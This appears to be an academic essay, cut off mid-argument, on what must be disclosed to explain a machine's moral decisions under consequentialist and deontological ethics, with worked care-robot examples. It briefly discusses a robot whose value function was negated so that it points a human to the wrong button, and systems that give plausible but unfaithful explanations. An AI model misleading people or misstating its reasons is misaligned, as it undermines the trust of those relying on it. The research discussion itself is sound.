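# Explaining machine moral decisions under consequentialist and deontological ethics

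## Machine moral decisions and the kinds of explanation

Machine ethics is the study of how to make computers and robots behave in morally acceptable ways when no person is controlling them. *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability* (Speith, 2024) describes it as a search for formal, unambiguous and implementable constraints on behaviour. The field draws on computer science and moral philosophy. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) counted 48 machines that researchers had built or had described in enough detail for others to build. The related field of machine explainability is concerned with making such systems understandable to the people who have a stake in them. The two fields overlap when a machine makes a decision that somebody may want to call wrong. What people need to know about the decision to criticise or defend it depends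 on what they think makes decisions wrong.

### The refused dose

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who did much of the early work in machine ethics, devised a case in which a care system reminds a patient to take a medication at the time a doctor prescribed. Taking it on time would make the patient slightly more comfortable, but the patient doesn't want to take it then. The system must either notify a supervisor of the refusal or not, and neither option harms the patient. Hooker and Kim (2018) used the case to argue against the Andersons in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*.

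The case is plausible. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports running its approach on both a real robot and a simulated one. In related work with a simulator, the robot's six possible actions included reminding a patient to take medication and notifying an overseer of problems. Here, the system can't avoid choosing, since silence is one of its two options. The case doesn't specify what the supervisor will do with the news or whether the patient ever agreed to such reports. The moral theory determines which of these details is needed.

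Consequentialism is the family of views on which rightness depends only on consequences. The best known is utilitarianism, which counts total well-being. On the classic version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines it, an act is right if and only if the good it brings to everyone, minus the bad, is greater than it would have been for any alternative. A past promise has no weight in itself, so breaking it can be wrong only because of the effects on people. In the case of the refused dose, a classic utilitarian would therefore consider only the decision's likely effects, such as whether the supervisor could get the patient to take the medication, how much comfort that would add, and whether the patient would trust the next reminder less. Other consequentialists count more than comfort. Some include freedom or fairness among the goods, and some count the violation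 of a right as a bad outcome, so respecting the patient's wish to be left alone can also count, as one more outcome of the decision.

Deontology is the family of views on which duties, rights or reasons require some acts and forbid others, whatever the total outcome. Alexander and Moore (2024), in *Deontological Ethics*, present it as a rival to consequentialism in guiding what people ought to choose. Tolmeijer and colleagues give an example of how the two can disagree. John wants to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work, but he is misinformed and accidentally tells her the truth. Sally gets to work sooner, but a follower of Immanuel Kant, the philosopher most closely tied to deontology, will still say that John acted wrongly. Many people's moral judgments also seem to depend on whether an agent intended a harm or only foresaw it, and whether the agent did it or allowed it. The Stanford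 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* attributes these distinctions to common sense.

In the bedside case, a deontological explanation draws on different facts, such as whether the patient consented to reports of this kind, whether anyone promised confidentiality, and whether the report would block something the patient had planned to do. Hooker and Kim's own analysis depends on consent and such interference. The system's reason for reporting may also matter, for example whether it reports to make the patient comfortable or to protect the institution against a complaint. The same message with the same effects could be permissible for one reason and wrong for the other. Outcomes can still matter. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a deontologist can use them to decide between two acts that differ in nothing else.

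An obvious worry about asking for a machine's reasons is that it may not have any in the sense that John does. Hooker and Kim answer that the human programmer is the agent, and that the machine's rules must be ones a human can ethically put there. This answer is sensible as long as a human did put the rules in the machine.

### Standards and procedures

Sorting machines into utilitarian and Kantian ones is ambiguous, because either label can describe the standard by which someone judges a decision or the procedure that produced it. Moral philosophers have long distinguished the two for human beings. Brad Hooker (a different Hooker from the one above) notes in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* that the simplest consequentialist theory uses the same calculation as its criterion of right and wrong and as its method for everyday choices. But the criterion and the method can differ. In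 *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, he argues that consequentialists should recommend making decisions mostly by rules, even though many of them give rules no part in what makes an act right.

A care system might run on a single instruction: if a patient who has agreed to reports refuses a dose, notify the supervisor. Its designers may have chosen this instruction out of respect for consent, or because they expected patients to do better under it than under any other, but the code would be identical. Tolmeijer and colleagues make this point about rule utilitarians, who favour whichever rules maximise well-being in the long run. A machine built on their theory can follow the same rules as a Kantian one. A consequentialist can also judge the system by how its patients fare, whatever its designers had in mind.

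The other system estimates the effects of each option and takes the one with the highest total. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes a system of this kind used in real robots, a "consequence engine" from the Bristol Robotics Lab. It simulates what the robot and the people near it will do next, scores each option on measures such as how close a human comes to danger, and picks the option with the best weighted sum. A deontologist can still judge a care system of this type. If it reported a patient who had never agreed to reports, it may have infringed that patient's rights, regardless of the total.

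A complete record of a machine's decision procedure can still lack the facts that a given judge needs, because designers tend to log what the procedure uses. The rule-following system records that the patient refused, that consent was on file and that a message went out, but a consequentialist cannot tell from this whether anyone ended up more comfortable. The outcome-scoring system records a set of numbers for each option, so a deontologist will find consent there only if the designers made it one of the scored items.

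### Explaining, justifying and sounding right

An explanation is an account of why the system made a decision, while a justification is an account of why the decision was right, or at least permissible. People often ask for both together, but either can exist without the other. Suppose a bug forwards every reply from one hospital room to the supervisor, including a patient's refusal of a dose. The bug explains why the message about the refusal was sent but doesn't justify sending it. If the patient had agreed to such reports, sending the message may still have been permissible, and an ethicist could argue this without knowing anything about the software.

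Reasons are distinct from both causes and justifications. On the theory of action that Hooker and Kim use, everything an agent does has physical causes, but an action also has a second kind of explanation, which gives the considerations the agent took to be sufficient for doing it. The agent can be mistaken about what is sufficient. For example, "The supervisor likes to know who the difficult patients are" is a reason for notifying, but a poor one. Stating the reasons therefore doesn't establish whether the decision was right, but it gives critics something specific to dispute.

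A faithful explanation cites what produced the decision, while a merely plausible one cites something that might well have produced it. The difference matters more as systems get better at producing prose. A system might notify because the patient's tone of voice resembled that of earlier patients who went on to complain. When asked why, it outputs that the medication would have made the patient more comfortable. That is true, and it might be a good reason for notifying, but it played no part in the decision. Any post-hoc explanation, meaning one that the system or some other method produces after the decision, carries this risk. It can still be correct, as when a program looks up which rule fired a minute ago and reports it.

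If an explanation misstates the system's reasons, a deontologist who judges acts partly by their reasons would be judging an act that never took place. A consequentialist might not mind in the case of this one message, because its effects are the same either way, but if she relies on the explanation to predict what the system will do with the next hundred patients, her predictions will be wrong.

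Because people disagree about the right verdict in hard cases, the philosopher James Moor suggests in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) that the most convincing test of a robot's ethical competence is to ask it for justifications and assess them. In his view, if they match or beat those of good human decision-makers, the robot has shown its competence in that area. Strictly, the test shows competence at justifying decisions, which may differ from competence at making them. The gap is slight for a system that prints the rule it has just applied, but it could be large for one that has learned to write persuasive text, and only evidence about how the system reached its decision can close it.

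People who ask for an explanation may also want either of two different things. Dennis and Fisher observe that understanding a machine can mean inspecting the design documents that set out its ethical rules or extracting an account of one decision after the fact. For example, the general principle might be to report refusals by patients who have consented, and the grounds for a single decision might be that this patient refused this dose at eight in the evening, with a signed consent form on file. Someone given only the principle cannot check whether the form exists, while someone given only the grounds cannot tell whether the system would treat another patient the same way. Some systems supply both. GenEth, a program by the Andersons, can report how two options compared on each ethical feature and then give the principle that settled the choice.

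### Transparent to whom, and for what

Calls for transparency tend to conflate these kinds of explanation. In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) define transparency in a way that helps to distinguish them. They call something transparent when relevant and understandable information about it is available and accessible to a target audience, and sufficient for that audience's purpose. Moral transparency is the special case in which the purpose is to give an account of how the thing supports or conflicts with relevant values and goals.

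Whether the care system is transparent depends on who needs to understand it, what they need to know, and why. The patient may want to contest the report, and would then need the grounds for one decision in plain words. A hospital auditor who wants to know whether the reporting policy does any good needs outcomes across many patients, but not the details of most individual cases. A programmer looking for a bug needs the code, which would be useless to the patient. Hayes and colleagues therefore deny that complete transparency of the algorithm is always necessary or always enough.

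Hayes and colleagues also distinguish transparency from openness. Openness is a willingness to disclose, whereas transparency is a state of affairs. A hospital could publish all of its software in good faith without its patients understanding it any better. The obstacles to transparency that Hayes and colleagues list include secrecy, most people's lack of the technical training to read what is disclosed, and the complexity of some learned systems, which even experts may not be able to follow. Willing disclosure removes secrecy but does little about the other two.

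### Where the ethics is, and where it came from

Whether a machine has any moral reasoning to disclose depends on how it works, and the usual terms for this come from Moor. His weakest category, the ethical impact agent, covers anything whose actions have moral consequences, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. His strongest, the full ethical agent, has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and normal adult humans are the prime example. The two categories in between matter most here. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor calls a machine an implicit ethical agent if its designers built ethical considerations into it, as they do with a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about a variety of situations, works out what to do even when principles conflict, and acts on that reasoning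 rather than merely conforming to ethics.

A pill dispenser that alerts the supervisor whenever a compartment stays full for an hour is an implicit agent, because its design reflects someone's earlier thinking about patient safety. If a patient refuses a dose, the dispenser can report only that the compartment was full, so any moral explanation has to come from its designers. An explicit agent, at least in principle, has moral reasoning of its own to report.

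Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, raise two objections to how Moor draws this line. First, they argue that a machine which receives a table of numbers for possible outcomes and calculates which action has the best total is no more a utilitarian than a pocket calculator is. They would class it as implicit, and the same may well apply to the outcome-scoring care system. Second, they object that Moor's test requires inspecting the machine's internal logic, which in complex systems is too opaque for the test to be useful to regulators. Their own test would rely on what an outside observer can establish. A machine counts as explicit if the best available theory for predicting its behaviour identifies certain actions as ethical, but nobody can guarantee that it will always choose them.

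The outside view is useful for deciding who is liable when a robot pushes a toddler down the stairs, which is one of their examples, but it leaves out too much to explain the robot's decision. An observer might establish that a care system behaves just as it would if it respected consent, and still not know whether consent played any part in its decisions. Moor concedes that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree, but his scheme remains in use. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, reassesses its value for regulation in light of the European Union's AI Act.

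Systems within each of Moor's categories can also differ in where their ethical behaviour came from. In programmed, or top-down, ethics, designers write moral principles or values into the system. In learned, or bottom-up, ethics, the system acquires its behaviour from examples, feedback or rewards. Moor thought that either approach might produce an explicit agent.

Tolmeijer and colleagues say that programmed systems behave predictably because they follow guidelines fixed in advance. However, human moral knowledge is seldom in the form a program needs, and some of it can be lost when it is converted. Work on this approach continues with Taylor Olson (2026), who is building a formal logic for Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. Olson objects that the usual hand-written axioms, such as "do not harm", ignore the agent's purposes and presume that people can list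 their moral intuitions.

Designers don't have to list the rules for a system that learns from examples. But the system needs many consistently labelled examples, and it may learn the wrong rule or make mistakes on cases unlike those in its training. A care system trained on nurses' past decisions about refused doses might learn to respect consent, but it might equally learn that nurses send fewer reports on the night shift.

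Hybrid ethics combines the two routes, as when the Andersons had their system learn, from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases, how to balance duties that they had specified and scored by hand. (Tolmeijer and colleagues also use "hybrid" for a machine that mixes moral theories, for instance by following duties until they conflict and then maximising utility. Designers could program such a machine from top to bottom.)

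If a rule was programmed, a critic can ask to see the line of code and find the person who wrote it. If the care system learned when to notify, there may be no such line, and perhaps nobody ever had the rule in mind. Hooker and Kim's suggestion that we examine the programmer's reasons then becomes harder to apply. That leaves two questions. What must a machine, or the people who answer for it, disclose so that others can judge its decision by its consequences, or by the duties and reasons involved? And how does that requirement change when the machine learned its ethical behaviour?

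## What a consequentialist needs to be told

Suppose the care system notifies the supervisor of the refused dose, and its makers explain that notifying had the best expected outcome. This is the right kind of explanation for a consequentialist because it is only about effects. But to check the claim, she has to repeat the comparison between notifying and not notifying, and the explanation doesn't give her the information she needs to do that. Neither does a signed consent form or the wording of the system's rules.

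The expected value of an option is a sum. For each outcome the option might lead to, multiply the outcome's probability by its value, then add up the results:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

Here *a* is the option and *o* is each possible outcome in turn. P(o | a) is the probability of *o* if the system takes *a*, and V(o) is the number the system's value function assigns to *o* according to how good or bad it is. An option has the best expected outcome if no alternative has a higher sum.

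### A refusal with numbers

In the Andersons' original case, neither option harms the patient, so there is little to calculate. In an invented variant with invented figures, missing the dose causes a relapse with probability p, and a relapse counts as a harm of 100. Notifying the supervisor has a 0.8 probability of preventing a relapse that would otherwise occur, but it also causes the patient distress, which counts as a harm of 4.

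If the system doesn't notify, the expected harm is 100p. If it does, a fifth of the relapse risk remains, so the expected harm is 20p + 4. Notifying therefore reduces the expected harm by 80p − 4, so it is the better option whenever p is more than 0.05. The table shows what happens on either side of that threshold, and when the values change instead of the risk.

| Assumptions | Expected harm without notifying | Expected harm with notifying | Gain from notifying |
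|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.06, distress counts 4 | 6.0 | 5.2 | +0.8 |
| p = 0.04, distress counts 4 | 4.0 | 4.8 | −0.8 |
| p = 0.06, distress counts 6 | 6.0 | 7.2 | −1.2 |
| p = 0.06, distress counts 4, supervisor's interrupted work counts 1 | 6.0 | 6.2 | −0.2 |

An estimate of one patient's risk could easily be off by two percentage points, which is enough to turn the gain of 0.8 into a loss of the same size. Raising the harm of distress from 4 to 6 raises the threshold to 7.5%, so a 6% risk no longer justifies sending the message. Counting the supervisor as well as the patient also reverses the verdict.

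Only a system that used the figures in the top row would notify. Yet the makers of all four systems could truthfully report that theirs had chosen the option with the best expected outcome. A critic who hears only this can't tell whether she disagrees with the system about the facts or about what matters. The difference is important because a doctor may be able to correct the 6%, while the patient is better placed to dispute the 4.

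### The inputs to the comparison

To check the decision, a consequentialist needs to know which options the system evaluated, what outcomes it forecast for each and with what probabilities, and how its value function scores those outcomes. She also needs to know whose interests it counted and how it added them together, how far ahead it forecast, and how much higher the chosen option scored than the next best one.

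The list of options matters because a system can compare its options correctly and still miss the best one. Suppose the care system could also repeat the reminder an hour later, which would avert half of the relapses and cause distress of only 1. At a risk of 6%, the expected harm would be 4, compared with 5.2 for notifying. A system that never generated this option would still correctly report that notifying was the better of the two it had, but someone reading the list might notice that the second reminder was missing.

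A consequentialist needs the probabilities even when everyone agrees on what will most likely happen. At a 6% risk of relapse, a patient who misses a dose will most likely be fine, and the only reason to notify is the unlikely relapse. A system that considered only the most likely outcome would therefore never notify, since notifying would appear to cause distress for no benefit.

There is more than one way to add up interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that classic utilitarianism combines many mostly independent claims, so a consequentialist can accept some and reject others. She might care about average well-being instead of the total, or give extra weight to people who are badly off. Comparing one person's interests with another's is also a problem. We can find out which of two things Jones prefers by asking what he would choose, but we can't learn from his answer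 whether his preference is stronger than Smith's. Scoring the patient's distress as 4 and the supervisor's interruption as 1 assumes some way of making this comparison, and a critic may want to know where the figures came from.

The weighting can decide the result by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) describes a society with a small group of 10,000 people and a large one of 100,000. Under one arrangement, each person in the small group has 1 unit of welfare and each person in the large group has 10, for a total of 1,010,000. Under another, the figures are 8 and 9, for a total of 980,000. If welfare is simply added up, the unequal arrangement is better. But if the welfare of the small, worse-off group counts five times as much, the totals become 1,050,000 and 1,300,000, and the more equal arrangement is better.

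The margin shows how large a mistake or omission would have to be to change the decision. If notifying won by only 0.8, a small neglected harm, such as the chance that the patient will hide the next refusal, could reverse the decision. If it had won by 40, a critic probably wouldn't find an omission large enough to do so.

### A robot that simulates before it acts

The Bristol Robotics Lab, where the consequence engine comes from, has built several robots that make such comparisons. Judging actions by their consequences is attractive partly because a machine can estimate them by running a simulation, according to Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes one such machine in enough detail to compare it with the list above.

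The researchers used two small humanoid robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One stood in for a human, and the other had an extra layer of software that evaluated its options before it acted. The researchers could designate either of the arena's two possible destinations as dangerous.

About once a second, the software inferred from the stand-in's gaze which destination it was heading for. It then considered up to five places where the robot could go: the two destinations and three points along the stand-in's predicted path, minus any that the robot couldn't reach first. For each place it extrapolated where both robots would end up, on the assumption that they walk in straight lines and stop when they come within half a metre of each other. Finally it gave each option a score. The basic ingredient was a safety level between 0 and 1, which depends on the final distance d from the danger,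 in metres:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

If the stand-in's safety was 0.75 or lower, the option's score was that number. If it was higher, the score combined the robot's own safety with whether the option obeyed an order. The software imposed the best option only if its score was at least 0.2 higher than the next best, which kept the robot from switching between options over tiny differences.

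The researchers chose this scoring to reproduce Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. In four experiments the robot behaved accordingly. It avoided a dangerous destination when it had no orders, but went there when the stand-in told it to. When the stand-in walked towards danger, the robot intercepted it, even though this brought the robot closer to the danger than the stand-in was. In the last experiment, the robot delayed carrying out an order until it had stopped the stand-in. Obedience is scored +1 or −1 as one more feature of an outcome, although Asimov's laws read like a list of duties.

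The published account contains almost everything on the consequentialist's list, including the options, the scores and the required margin, but it gives no probabilities because the robot has none. The robot extrapolates a single future for each option, so strictly speaking it doesn't calculate expected value. This works for a robot walking slowly across a room, but it would fail in the relapse case, where the most likely future is harmless.

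The account also lets a reader ask where the numbers came from. Vanderelst and Winfield say they chose the two constants in the safety formula arbitrarily and that other values give qualitatively similar results. With their values, the stand-in's safety passes 0.75 at about 36 centimetres from the danger. If the 0.25 in the formula were 0.5, this distance would be about 61 centimetres. The difference hardly matters when the danger is imaginary, but with a hot stove, the choice of constant would determine how close a person could get to the stove before the robot ignored her orders.

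*An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes an earlier version of the design that included a way of reporting all this to people. The software layer has access to all the data behind each choice, so it could produce a report after a failure. Vanderelst and Winfield also propose a module to translate its evaluations for untrained users. Their example is a robot that tells a person it stopped her from entering a room because it considered the room dangerous. That explanation may be all she wants at the time, but if she later complains, she will need to know how dangerous the room was considered to be, what alternatives it was compared with, and whose measure of danger was used.

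*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) shows how much a robot's behaviour depends on its value function. In this later experiment, the robot has information about which of two buttons on the floor brings a reward, while a stand-in for a human has to guess. The robot can do nothing, walk to either button or point to either one. When it scores options by the stand-in's results, it directs the stand-in away from the wrong button. When it scores them by its own results, it goes to the correct button itself, whatever the stand-in is doing. When the researchers negate the stand-in's score, the robot points to the wrong button whenever the stand-in is heading for the right one. The three versions differ by one line of code. They have the same options and forecasting method, and each picks the highest-scoring option.

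Vanderelst and Winfield take this as a warning that manufacturers, users or hackers could corrupt an ethical robot, and they doubt that it is wise to build ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. An explanation must therefore give a critic the value function that was running when the machine made its decision, because the one in the design documents may have been changed.

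A successor to the robot keeps that kind of record. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues added a logging module modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It stores time-stamped records of both robots' positions, the options, the measurements for each option and the steps of reasoning behind the choice. In one trial, the stand-in was walking towards danger and the log listed five options. Three would have let the stand-in come closer than the permitted distance. Of the other two, the robot chose the one that kept the robot itself farther from the danger. In that trial, the simulation also misjudged how long the movements would take, so the robot met the stand-in from the side instead of on its path, but still stopped it in time.

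Bremner and colleagues also abandoned the single desirability score, because it made decisions hard for people to understand and hard to verify formally. Their robot compares options on human safety first and considers the next measure only if the options are about equally acceptable on safety. This is easier to follow, but a consequentialist might object to how it values outcomes. A care system that put relapse first in this way would notify whenever doing so reduced a relapse risk that was above some threshold, however much distress the notification caused. She would want to know the threshold, because it now helps determine the decision, as the figures 100 and 4 did before.

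Sometimes the options are so close in value that the best explanation of a choice isn't a moral one. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave an earlier, wheeled robot two human stand-ins to save, both heading for a virtual hole and equally far from the robot. Over 33 runs, it saved at least one about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. In some runs it hesitated between the two and saved neither. When it did save one, the cause was usually noise, since slight differences in starting position and timing led it to detect one danger before the other. It would therefore be misleading to explain why the robot saved one rather than the other by the value of the outcomes.

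### Forecasts and results

The discussion so far has been about disclosing the machine's forecast, but some consequentialists don't judge acts by forecasts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the classic view is that only an act's actual consequences make it right or wrong, regardless of what anyone foresaw, could have foreseen or intended. Other consequentialists judge an act by its expected value when the agent chose it.

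The two views lead to different verdicts whenever somebody is unlucky. Reducing Suffering's *Instrumental Judgment and Expectational Consequentialism* gives the example of Bob, who is choosing between two medical procedures for a patient. One causes ten minutes of pain for certain. The other has a 90% chance of causing none and a 10% chance of causing twenty minutes, so the expected pain is only two minutes. Bob picks the second, and the patient suffers for twenty minutes. He chose correctly by expected value, but chose the worse procedure by actual consequences.

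The disagreement affects most cases in which the care system sends a message. If 1,000 patients refuse a dose and each has a 6% risk of relapse, 60 of them would relapse without the messages. Notifying every time prevents 48 of these relapses, which saves 4,800 units of harm, but it also causes 4,000 units of distress, leaving a net benefit of 800 units. For the other 952 patients, the message causes only distress. Someone who judges by actual consequences therefore has to say that the system acted wrongly in over 95% of cases, while someone who judges by expected value can say that it was right every time.

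Someone who judges by expected value needs the forecast the system had when it made the decision. She may also want the evidence behind it. If the system estimated the risk at 6% but the patient's file supported an estimate of 4%, notifying was the best choice given the system's estimate, but it would have been wrong given the estimate the system should have made.

Someone who judges by actual consequences doesn't need the forecast, but she does need to know how the patient fared and how the patient would have fared without the notification. The second fact is harder to get than the forecast, because no log contains it. When a patient doesn't relapse after a notification, nobody can tell whether the supervisor prevented a relapse or whether none was going to happen. Comparing many similar patients, some with notifications and some without, would show roughly how many relapses the notifications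 prevent, but not which ones. On this view, the makers of a care system may never be able to show that a particular decision was right, however much they disclose.

### Acts and rules

Consequentialists also disagree about whether to assess each act or the rules behind it. An act-consequentialist compares each act with its alternatives, as a classic utilitarian does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a full rule-consequentialist holds that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that are justified by their good consequences.

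Suppose that half the patients on a ward have a 2% risk of relapse after a missed dose and half have a 10% risk, and that the care system follows the rule of reporting every refusal. A report gains 4 for a high-risk patient and loses 2.4 for a low-risk one, so the rule gains 0.8 on average and is better than never reporting. When the system reports a low-risk patient, the act-consequentialist needs to know that patient's risk, and she will conclude that the report was a mistake. The rule-consequentialist needs to know the mix of patients on the ward and the rule's effects across all of them. She also needs to know which other rules the designers considered, because reporting only patients with a risk above 5% would gain 2 on average instead of 0.8.

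The designers might have good reasons for preferring the cruder rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four reasons why calculating case by case tends to backfire. Agents often lack the information, gathering it can take more effort than the decision justifies, agents miscalculate, and people may stop trusting agents who would break a promise whenever they calculated that breaking it was better. The last reason is controversial among philosophers, but all four could apply on the ward. For instance, if estimating each patient's risk takes a blood test, the simple rule may be better. The designers would then have to disclose the cost of the test, which no record of an individual decision would include.

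Hooker, who wants consequentialists to decide mostly by rules, warns that this can create a problem for those who still judge each act by its results. On the ward, they would have to say that the system followed the rule it should have followed and still acted wrongly towards the low-risk patient. An explanation for them would have to give the reasons for the rule and describe the loss in this instance.

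### Where the forecast stops

One might object that nobody can meet these demands, because an act's consequences continue indefinitely and no machine can compute them. Any forecast has to stop somewhere, so the "best expected outcome" is always based on an incomplete calculation.

The robots show the problem on a small scale, because considering more options meant looking less far ahead. The simulator that Winfield and colleagues used ran about 600 times faster than real time, and the robot updated its choice every half second, which left 300 seconds of simulated time to share among all its options. The researchers chose to look ten seconds ahead, which allowed about 30 options. Looking twenty seconds ahead would have allowed only 15.

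Faster computers give limited help, because each extra option can double the number of combinations to check. Stenseke (2023) illustrates this with a salad bar in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*. If the taste of a salad depends on how its ingredients combine, finding the best salad from 30 ingredients means checking more than a billion combinations, which would take about 34 years at one per second. A care system that can perform or skip each of 30 actions in a day faces the same number of combinations if their effects interact, and more if it also considers how the patient might respond. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that designers have to settle for decisions that are good enough and arrive in time.

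Della Foresta (2020) defends consequentialist machines in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, arguing that a machine only has to do as well as a human moral agent, and that humans can be consequentialists while being far from omniscient. A machine could use the same shortcuts as people, concentrating on its immediate surroundings and heavily discounting effects in the distant future.

This answer is a convincing defence of building such machines, but it makes disclosure more important. A machine might discount a distant effect because it is hard to predict, which is a judgment about evidence, or because it is distant, which is a judgment about value that many consequentialists would reject. The same number in the code could represent either judgment, so a critic needs to know where the forecast stopped and why.

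Even knowing this, she may not be able to tell whether the decision was right. If she judges by expected value, she can set aside remote effects that give her no reason to favour either option, but not effects beyond the cut-off that predictably favour one. If patients who have been reported once tend to hide later refusals, a forecast that ends on the same evening will always make notifying look better than it is. She can test for this by extending the forecast and seeing whether the margin of 0.8 holds. Someone who judges by actual consequences is in a worse position, because the remote effects count whether or not anyone could have predicted them.

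The difficulty also gives a consequentialist no reason to switch to another moral theory. Stenseke examined problems drawn from deontology and from virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express, and found most of them intractable too.

### What an explanation is worth

A different objection comes from within consequentialism. If only consequences matter, then giving an explanation is an act like any other, and the makers of a machine should give one only when that does more good than withholding it. They could then ignore the list of disclosures whenever following it wouldn't do more good.

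People who want consequentialist machines to explain themselves often appeal to the benefits of explanation. In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino imagine a robot that works perfectly and finds the best act in a complicated situation. People can't follow the calculation, so they may conclude that the robot did wrong. An explanation they can understand would give them grounds for trusting it. Bremner and colleagues also mention trust, and add that records help investigators find the causes of accidents and correct them.

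A consequentialist should concede that these benefits vary with the case. In the first row of the table, notifying gained only 0.8. If reading about the risk of relapse would upset the patient by more than that, sending her a full account of the forecast would do more harm than the original decision did good. It may be better to store the record and produce it on request. A consequentialist could even defend keeping some of it secret, if secrecy had better results.

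However, the objection confuses what someone needs to judge a decision with what the makers ought to hand over. The patient's distress may be a good reason not to show her the forecast, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether notifying was best. If the makers claim that withholding the forecast does more good than harm, they are making another claim about expected outcomes, and checking it requires knowing the options, probabilities and values behind it, just as checking the decision to notify did.

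Valuing explanations for the trust they produce also carries a risk. Alaieri and Vellino suggest that good explanations might eventually convince people of robots' superior ability to make ethical decisions. A false explanation could do that too, and might even score higher than a true one if the system's value function rewards trust. The harm would come later, when people relied on the system in cases it handles badly. Bremner and colleagues' log is less exposed to this problem because it stores the measurements and reasoning at each step, before anyone asks for an explanation.

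## What a deontologist needs to be told

If the makers of the care system handed over everything on the consequentialist's list, from the options and probabilities to the margin between the best two options, a deontologist could check all the arithmetic and still not know whether the system wronged the patient. The list leaves out the hospital's reason for wanting the reports, and any consent given or promise made.

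A deontologist needs to know the reason for an act because two acts can look the same from outside and still be morally different. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) demonstrates this with a theorem prover, a program that constructs formal proofs. Singh added Kant's rule that we should act only on maxims that everyone could follow. A maxim is the principle on which an agent acts, and Singh's version consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. A liar and a joker both knowingly say something false, but only the liar's goal requires somebody to believe it. If we assume that people stop believing a statement once everyone makes it falsely, the program can prove that lying is wrong and joking is permissible. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) makes the same point about a woman who cuts another person with a knife. Her maxim fails Kant's test if she is murdering a rival for a job,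 but passes if she is a surgeon saving a willing patient's life.

When duties conflict, a critic needs to know which one takes priority as well as the reason for the decision. Suppose the care system has one rule to report refused doses and another to tell nobody when a patient has asked for privacy. If a patient who asked for privacy refuses a dose, both rules apply. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) makes the priority explicit using a logic by the philosopher John Horty. Each moral reason is a default rule, such as "if a patient refuses, report it", and a separate ordering ranks the rules. The machine's obligations follow from the rules that apply and their ranking, so a record of the winning rule alone would omit the duty it overrode.

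The ranking can also change with the situation. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), one duty can outrank another when the machine expects to succeed well enough at fulfilling the first. On the ward, protecting the patient might outrank privacy only when a message is likely enough to prevent a relapse. A deontologist would then need to be told how likely the machine thought that was and how likely it had to be.

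Exceptions matter for similar reasons. According to Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, the philosopher Thomas Scanlon thinks that almost every moral principle has exceptions and that applying a principle properly requires understanding what justifies them. If the hospital promised privacy "except in emergencies", a patient would want to know why a missed dose counted as one.

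### Action plans

Hooker and Kim's account is useful here because it states precisely what a reason has to include. They hold that a decision to act always has the form "if these reasons apply, do this", which they call an action plan. One of their examples is a shopper who steals a watch from an open display:

C₁ ∧ C₂ ⇒ A

C₁ is that he would like a new watch, C₂ is that he can get away with stealing one, and A is that he steals it. The symbol ∧ means "and". The arrow means that he takes the two conditions as sufficient reason for the theft, not that they caused it. The list of conditions has to be complete, so that he would steal whenever they all held, and he must regard each one as necessary. If learning that a shop assistant might lose her job would stop him, his plan has a third condition.

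Hooker and Kim then argue that whether a reason is valid can't depend on who has it. If the shopper's reasons justify theft for him, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply. His plan therefore has to pass a generalization test:

◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) )

C(a) means that the reasons apply to agent *a*, and A(a) means that *a* does the act. The part beginning with ∀x means that everyone adopts the same plan. P means that all this is physically possible, and ◇ means that *a* can believe so without being irrational. The shopper must therefore be able to believe that he could still steal the watch for his reasons in a world where everyone with those reasons steals. He can't, because shops would put their watches under glass and he would no longer get away with it.

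The claim about shops is empirical, and *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) suggests asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft. A deontologist who uses this test therefore also needs a forecast, but of a world in which everyone acts alike. That forecast may be very different from the one the machine made.

Mistakes about such facts can change the verdict even if the machine states its reason correctly. In one of Olson's proofs, Karli wants to get travel money by falsely promising to repay a friend. The proof that this is wrong uses the facts that other people want travel money too, that the promise works only if the friend believes it, and that people believe such promises only where nobody makes false ones. Without these facts no contradiction follows, and Olson's rule would permit the false promise. (The last fact is also too strong, since promising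 survives some cheating. Olson acknowledges that the logic can't yet express "most" or "few".)

### The ambulance driver's reason

The generalization test applies only to the reasons someone supplies, so a misleading statement of those reasons can produce the wrong verdict. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who turns on the siren and lights when there is no medical emergency, because he is late for an appointment with his boss. He might state his plan as using the siren if he is late for his boss, the traffic is heavy enough to make him late without it, and he can get away with it.

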